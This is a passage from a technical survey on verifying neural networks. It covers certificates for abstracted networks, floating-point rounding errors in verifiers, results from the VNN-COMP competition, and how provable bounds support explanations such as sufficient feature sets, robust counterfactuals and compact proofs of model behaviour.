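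An existing proof-producing version of Marabou can supply the property certificate. The new part is the containment certificate, which the paper works out for the CORA reduction. This certificate starts from the original network, with every bias written as an interval of zero width, and adds one step for each layer. At each step, the checker confirms the deleted neurons' ranges, that the remaining weights match the original ones, and that the added interval equals those ranges multiplied by the neurons' outgoing weights. None of this requires a search, so exact arithmetic is practical. The checker would catch the wrong bias interval in the paper's example.

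Elboher and colleagues have not implemented or measured the framework. They expect smaller proofs because abstract networks have fewer neurons. This is plausible, but looser bounds could also force the verifier to split more cases.

Global abstractions could also reduce the number of certificates needed. The CORA ranges depend on P, so a question about inputs outside P needs a new containment certificate. The sign-class rules depend only on the weights and on the inputs being non-negative, so one certificate could be reused for every later question about the same output.

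Another approach is to prove the certifying program itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a program that decides whether a small change to an input could alter a network's classification of it. The paper also shows that attackers could exploit earlier, unverified implementations. Some of these used power iteration to estimate how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so it can make a network look more robust than it is.

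### Bounds that fail on the deployed network

The proofs above use real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) separates rounding in the certifier, which can produce a wrong bound, from rounding in the network, which can make the network's output differ from that of the function in the proof.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 but evaluates to 0 in double precision with downward rounding, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. If a network performs this calculation, a proof over real numbers could correctly certify an output of 1 while the deployed network returns 0. *TAO* (2025) adds that the order of additions can vary between software and hardware systems, so the same network may return different numbers for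 the same input.

Directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, places 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact result, 1, and the deployed network's output. But if the certifier subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1, every step is exact and it returns [1, 1], which excludes the deployed output. Directed rounding therefore makes a bound sound for the real-valued network, but to cover the deployed network, the certifier must also account for the order and precision of that network's operations.

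Rounding error matters especially for GINNACER because its interval has zero width at the centroid. Any rounding difference between the original and the rewritten formula puts the deployed output outside that interval. A sound implementation therefore has to return a narrow interval there instead of a single value.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested verifiers on nine networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. They first switched off the attacks that verifiers normally use to find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN, and the GPU version of the verifier PyRAT each wrongly reported that two networks had no violation. PyRAT's CPU version, which uses directed rounding, made no errors but finished only one of the nine networks.

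Their own solver, JET, uses directed rounding on a graphics processor. It narrows intervals forwards and backwards through the network and splits the input box when this isn't enough. JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine instances and timed out on the rest.

The errors are consistent with rounding problems, although the experiment doesn't rule out other bugs. The test is also unusually sensitive to small errors. Its networks accept an input only if one output is at most zero, and this output is positive unless every coordinate of the input is exactly 0 or 1. This output is therefore exactly zero for every counterexample, so a tiny error can exclude the counterexample. Properties with some slack should be less vulnerable.

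VNN-COMP 2026 changed its rules because of such borderline cases. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with zero tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible, but that it still depends on rounding.

### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, compared with eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million and included convolutional networks, residual networks (whose layers also pass their inputs on unchanged) and small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved and no wrong answers. Its developers built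 it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about the largest network, but some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. It solved only 38 of 60 questions on a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers, chosen to include hard cases. It solved 123 of 200 questions about the vision transformers, which have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

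None of the tool descriptions mentions merging neurons or building a global abstraction. The best tools use graphics processors to compute linear bounds for the inputs in each question, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. CORA's developers published the method for deleting neurons, but even they describe their entry as propagating sets through the network and splitting them.

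The competition format may be part of the reason. Each question runs separately with its own time limit, so a tool would have to build a global abstraction within the time allowed for one question. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions. If that mode let tools keep results between questions about the same network, it could test whether a reusable abstraction saves more time than it takes to build.

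## What global bounds contribute to explanation

An explanation is meant to help a person understand why a network gives the outputs it does. Given a simpler function that bounds the network's output, people could study that function in place of the network, use its bounds to prove that an explanation of a decision is correct, or judge an explanation by how tight a bound it leads to.

### Reading the simpler function

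In the running example, the simpler function is easy to read. The sign-splitting method gives the bounds 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). These show that, throughout the quadrant, the output is positive whenever x₁ is more than twice x₂ and zero whenever x₂ is at least twice x₁. The GINNACER abstraction with centroid (3, 1) also shows that, where x₂ is at most half of x₁, the output rises by 5 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 7 for each unit of x₂.

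A network with two hidden neurons hardly needs a simpler version. In a larger network, GINNACER keeps an affine term for every neuron, so its abstraction contains at least as many numbers as the original. The merging methods can leave few enough neurons for a person to read, but their intervals then bound the output only loosely.

### Input features that are enough for a decision

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the decision, however the other features vary. In the version that verifiers can handle, the other features vary only within a distance ε of their current values. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if we remove any one feature.

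Suppose the running example controls an alarm that sounds when the output exceeds 3.5. At (3, 1) the output is 8, so the alarm sounds. Let each free input vary by up to 1.

- If we fix x₁ at 3, the output never falls below 4, its value at (3, 2). The alarm keeps sounding.
- If we fix x₂ at 1, the output can fall to 3, at (2, 1). The alarm can stop.

So x₁ alone is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the output can fall to 2 if both inputs are free.

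The standard search starts with all features and tries to free them one at a time, using a verifier each time to check whether the decision could change. A digit image with 784 pixels requires 784 verifier calls on the full network.

### Searching on a reduced network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up this search by running most of the queries on smaller networks. It uses the CORA reduction, which deletes neurons and adds their ranges to the next layer's biases. The reduced network returns an interval for each class's score. A set of features is sufficient for the reduced network if the predicted class's lower bound is always at least as high as every other class's upper bound. The original scores lie inside these intervals, so any such set is also sufficient for the original network.

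For each feature, the method runs a counterexample-guided loop like that of Elboher and colleagues. The loop uses a reduced network that is valid when this feature and all those already freed vary within ε. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, the method frees the feature. If a counterexample also changes the original network's decision, the feature has to stay fixed.

The search begins with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each refinement. Given enough time, it finds the same set as the standard search.

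In the alarm example, deleting the second neuron leaves ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + [0, 12]. With x₁ fixed at 3, the lower bound never falls below 4, which proves that x₂ can vary. If x₁ also varies, the verifier can return (2, 2), where the original output is only 2, so x₁ has to stay fixed. The search has found the minimal set, {x₁}, using half of the network. With the sign-splitting method, the lower bound falls to 0 at (3, 2), where the true output is 4, so without refinement the search would have kept both features.

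The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in an image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to a free pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time with the full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time with reduced networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
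| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels kept, full network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels kept, reduced networks | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Both searches end with the same set if they run to completion, so the reduced networks gave smaller sets only because of the time limit. They make the search faster because each question is easier to answer on a smaller network. On the traffic signs, a question took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. But a very small network can't free many pixels. On the digits, a search that always used 10% of the neurons kept 507 pixels, compared with 285 at 50% and 373 at 90%.

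Two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, look for sufficient sets by sampling, without proving that the sets are sufficient. On 100 images from each data set, at most 25% of their sets were sufficient. Anchors took about a second per image. SIS was slower than the provable method on the digits, at 323 seconds, but faster on the other two data sets.

The guarantee covers only small changes to pixels outside the set, at most 1% of a pixel's full range, or 0.1% for CIFAR-10. Allowing larger changes quickly enlarges the sets. In a separate test on the digits, the average set had 59 pixels for changes of up to 0.007, 153 for 0.010 and 219 for 0.012. The network may therefore still depend heavily on a pixel outside the set, even though tiny changes to it don't matter. In one traffic-sign image, the search, using only 10% of the neurons, left the red ring around the sign out of the set. This doesn't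 show that the network would recognise the sign without its ring.

Each of these abstractions depends on the image, on ε and on which features are free, so none of them is global. A global abstraction would transfer the guarantee in the same way and would not need rebuilding when these change. The alarm example shows this, since the interval [0, 12] is valid on the whole square from 0 to 4. But in image networks, deleted neurons would have much wider ranges over the whole domain. If the score intervals overlap at the image itself, even the set of all pixels fails the test, and the abstraction cannot support any explanation.

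### Freeing many features at once

Linear bounds can also support provable explanations without deleting any neurons. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses CROWN to bound how far each rival class's score can rise relative to the predicted class's score. The coefficients of these bounds limit how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead. If these limits, summed over a group of pixels, do not exceed the lead over any rival, we can free them all together.

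For the alarm, 2x₁ − x₂ is a linear lower bound on the output near (3, 1). Its value there is 5, which is 1.5 above the threshold. Letting x₂ vary by 1 lowers the bound by at most 1, so we can free x₂. Letting x₁ vary by 1 could lower it by 2, which is more than the 1.5 margin.

Checking features one at a time doesn't show that they can vary together. If the alarm's threshold is lowered to 2.5, the alarm stays on when either input varies alone, because the output stays at or above 4 in one case and 3 in the other. When both vary, the output can fall to 2, which turns the alarm off. Adding up how far each input can lower the output avoids the mistake of assuming that both can vary because each can vary alone.

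Finding the largest group is a knapsack problem with one weight limit for each rival class. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VERIX+, an earlier tool that relies on exact verifiers. They also produced explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, which exact methods could not handle. Their bounds are valid only near the chosen image, so the method does not need a smaller network or a global abstraction.

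### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected mortgage applicant which changes would lead to approval. If the bank retrains its network while the applicant makes those changes, the new network may reject the application anyway.

Jiang and colleagues use interval networks to check whether a counterfactual stays valid when retraining changes the network's parameters slightly. Their intervals cover a family of retrained networks instead of merged neurons. A counterfactual is robust to parameter changes of up to δ if its whole output interval falls on the desired side of the decision boundary.

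In the simplest example, a model accepts an application when −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero. It rejects (0.7, 0.5) and accepts (0.7, 0.7), where the sum is exactly zero. If retraining can change each weight by up to 0.1, the sum at (0.7, 0.7) can be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14, so a retrained model might reject it. At (0.7, 0.86) the sum stays between 0.004 and 0.316, so every model with weights in that range accepts it.

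Because the weight intervals do not depend on the input and the family includes the original network, the construction is a global interval abstraction of that network for non-negative inputs. But it keeps every neuron, so it is no simpler than the original. Its margin reflects how much retraining could change the output.

The main experiments used four tabular datasets and networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. The table compares a method that looks for the closest counterfactual with a version that moves further from the original input until the interval test succeeds. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that still worked, measured over 15 retrained networks.

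| Data | Validity, closest | Validity, robust | Distance, closest | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48.5% | 100% | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 25.6% | 99.8% | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Consumer credit | 63.3% | 100% | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Home equity credit | 22% | 100% | 0.014 | 0.031 |

The robust counterfactuals require changes 1.4 to 2.3 times as large. Finding 20 of them took between 1 and 19 seconds. A second method, which picks the nearest training example that passes the interval test, reached 100% validity on all four data sets. With a larger δ, it took up to 11 minutes to find 20 counterfactuals.

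The proof covers only networks whose weights stay within δ of the original's. Some of the 15 networks were retrained from scratch, which can change weights by any amount, so the counterfactuals' high validity on those networks was measured but not guaranteed. Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest δ for which every counterfactual in a validation set survived. This δ was only about as large as the weight changes from updating the network with 2% of the new data. The test is conservative because it guards against the worst combination of weight changes, which retraining rarely produces.

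### Proof length as a test of an explanation

Researchers can also use bounds to test explanations found by other means. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that a good explanation of this algorithm should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Claiming an accuracy of at least zero takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation should give a strong bound from a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this test as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

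Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. In each network, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network copies what it attends to. The positions of the numbers in the sequence hardly matter. Because of this structure, a proof can handle similar sequences as a group and assume the worst case within each group.

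| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group sequences by the size of their numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores crudely | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computation than the one in the first, but its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs lower the bound much more.

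Part of this loss has the same cause as in interval arithmetic. We can find a lower bound for f(x, y) + g(y, z) by minimising the two terms separately, but the two minima may use different values of y. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by moving the average of g over z into the first term, so that only the variation around this average needs a separate bound. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

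The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. One simplification assumes that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. When this assumption was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds. But small unexplained errors compound when a proof assumes they combine in the worst possible way. Approximating several matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting proof established nothing useful.

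These theorems cover the whole input domain, but they bound only average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% does not identify the sequences on which the network might fail, or limit how wrong its scores could be there. An interval abstraction gives more information, since it bounds the scores on every input. We can also get an accuracy bound from it by counting the inputs where the lower bound on the correct answer's score exceeds the upper bound on every other answer's score.

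Later work comes closer to bounding each output. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a finite group, such as two reorderings of five objects. Earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of these networks. Wu and colleagues built an idealised network from their own explanation. For each pair of inputs, their proof bounds the correct answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network, then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be correct for that pair.

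An incorrect explanation can weaken a bound but cannot make it false. Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on reorderings of five objects, three times faster than checking every pair. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This is evidence that the new explanation captures more, although they may have missed a better way to use the earlier ones.

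In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a ReLU layer in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle. This let them bound the approximation error for every input in time proportional to the number of neurons. For the network's four main frequencies, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The calculation leaves out smaller components of the layer, so it does not bound the network's full output.

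People had to construct all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate them with a crosscoder, a model that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared set of learned features. If εₗ is the error bound after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can stretch a difference and eₗ is the new error from describing that layer by its features. Interval widths follow the same kind of inequality when we chain simplified layers. In the small language models tested, the bounds were useful within a single layer but too loose to establish anything about the whole network.

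### The objection from meaning

Merged neurons need not have any human meaning. In the rescaled version of the running example, merging gives the upper bound 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). The 3 comes from one original neuron and the −1 from the other, so the merged neuron computes a sum that neither of them computes. Anything we had learned about what the original neurons detect would not carry over. The intervals can also be too wide to show whether the output is positive, as with GINNACER's interval of [−2, 2] at (1, 1).

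A person can propose an explanation in terms that make sense, then use bounds to check how much of the network's behaviour it is guaranteed to account for. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. They keep the circuit's components, fix the rest of the network at constant values, and use a verifier to prove that the outputs change by at most δ throughout a region of inputs.

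If h is the circuit's output, then [h(x) − δ, h(x) + δ] is an interval abstraction on that region. For the running example on the square from 0 to 4, we can keep the first neuron and fix the second at 2, the midpoint of its range [0, 4]. Its outgoing weight is 3, so δ = 3 · 2 = 6. This gives ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + [0, 12], the same abstraction as deleting the second neuron and adding its error back. The first neuron still computes what it did in the original network.

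Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while their own circuits were proven to match it across the whole input region. They also look for small circuits, because researchers generally consider these easier to interpret. But a circuit can contain useless parts even if removing any one component breaks it. In their example, three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one can change it.

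This reply answers only part of the objection. The circuit guarantees are local, and an original neuron may have no clear meaning, which is one reason researchers describe activity with learned features instead. An interval may also be wide either because the explanation is incomplete or because the bound is loose. In the modular-addition network, the actual error was at most 5%, but someone who saw only the bound of up to 70% could easily have concluded that the explanation was poor.
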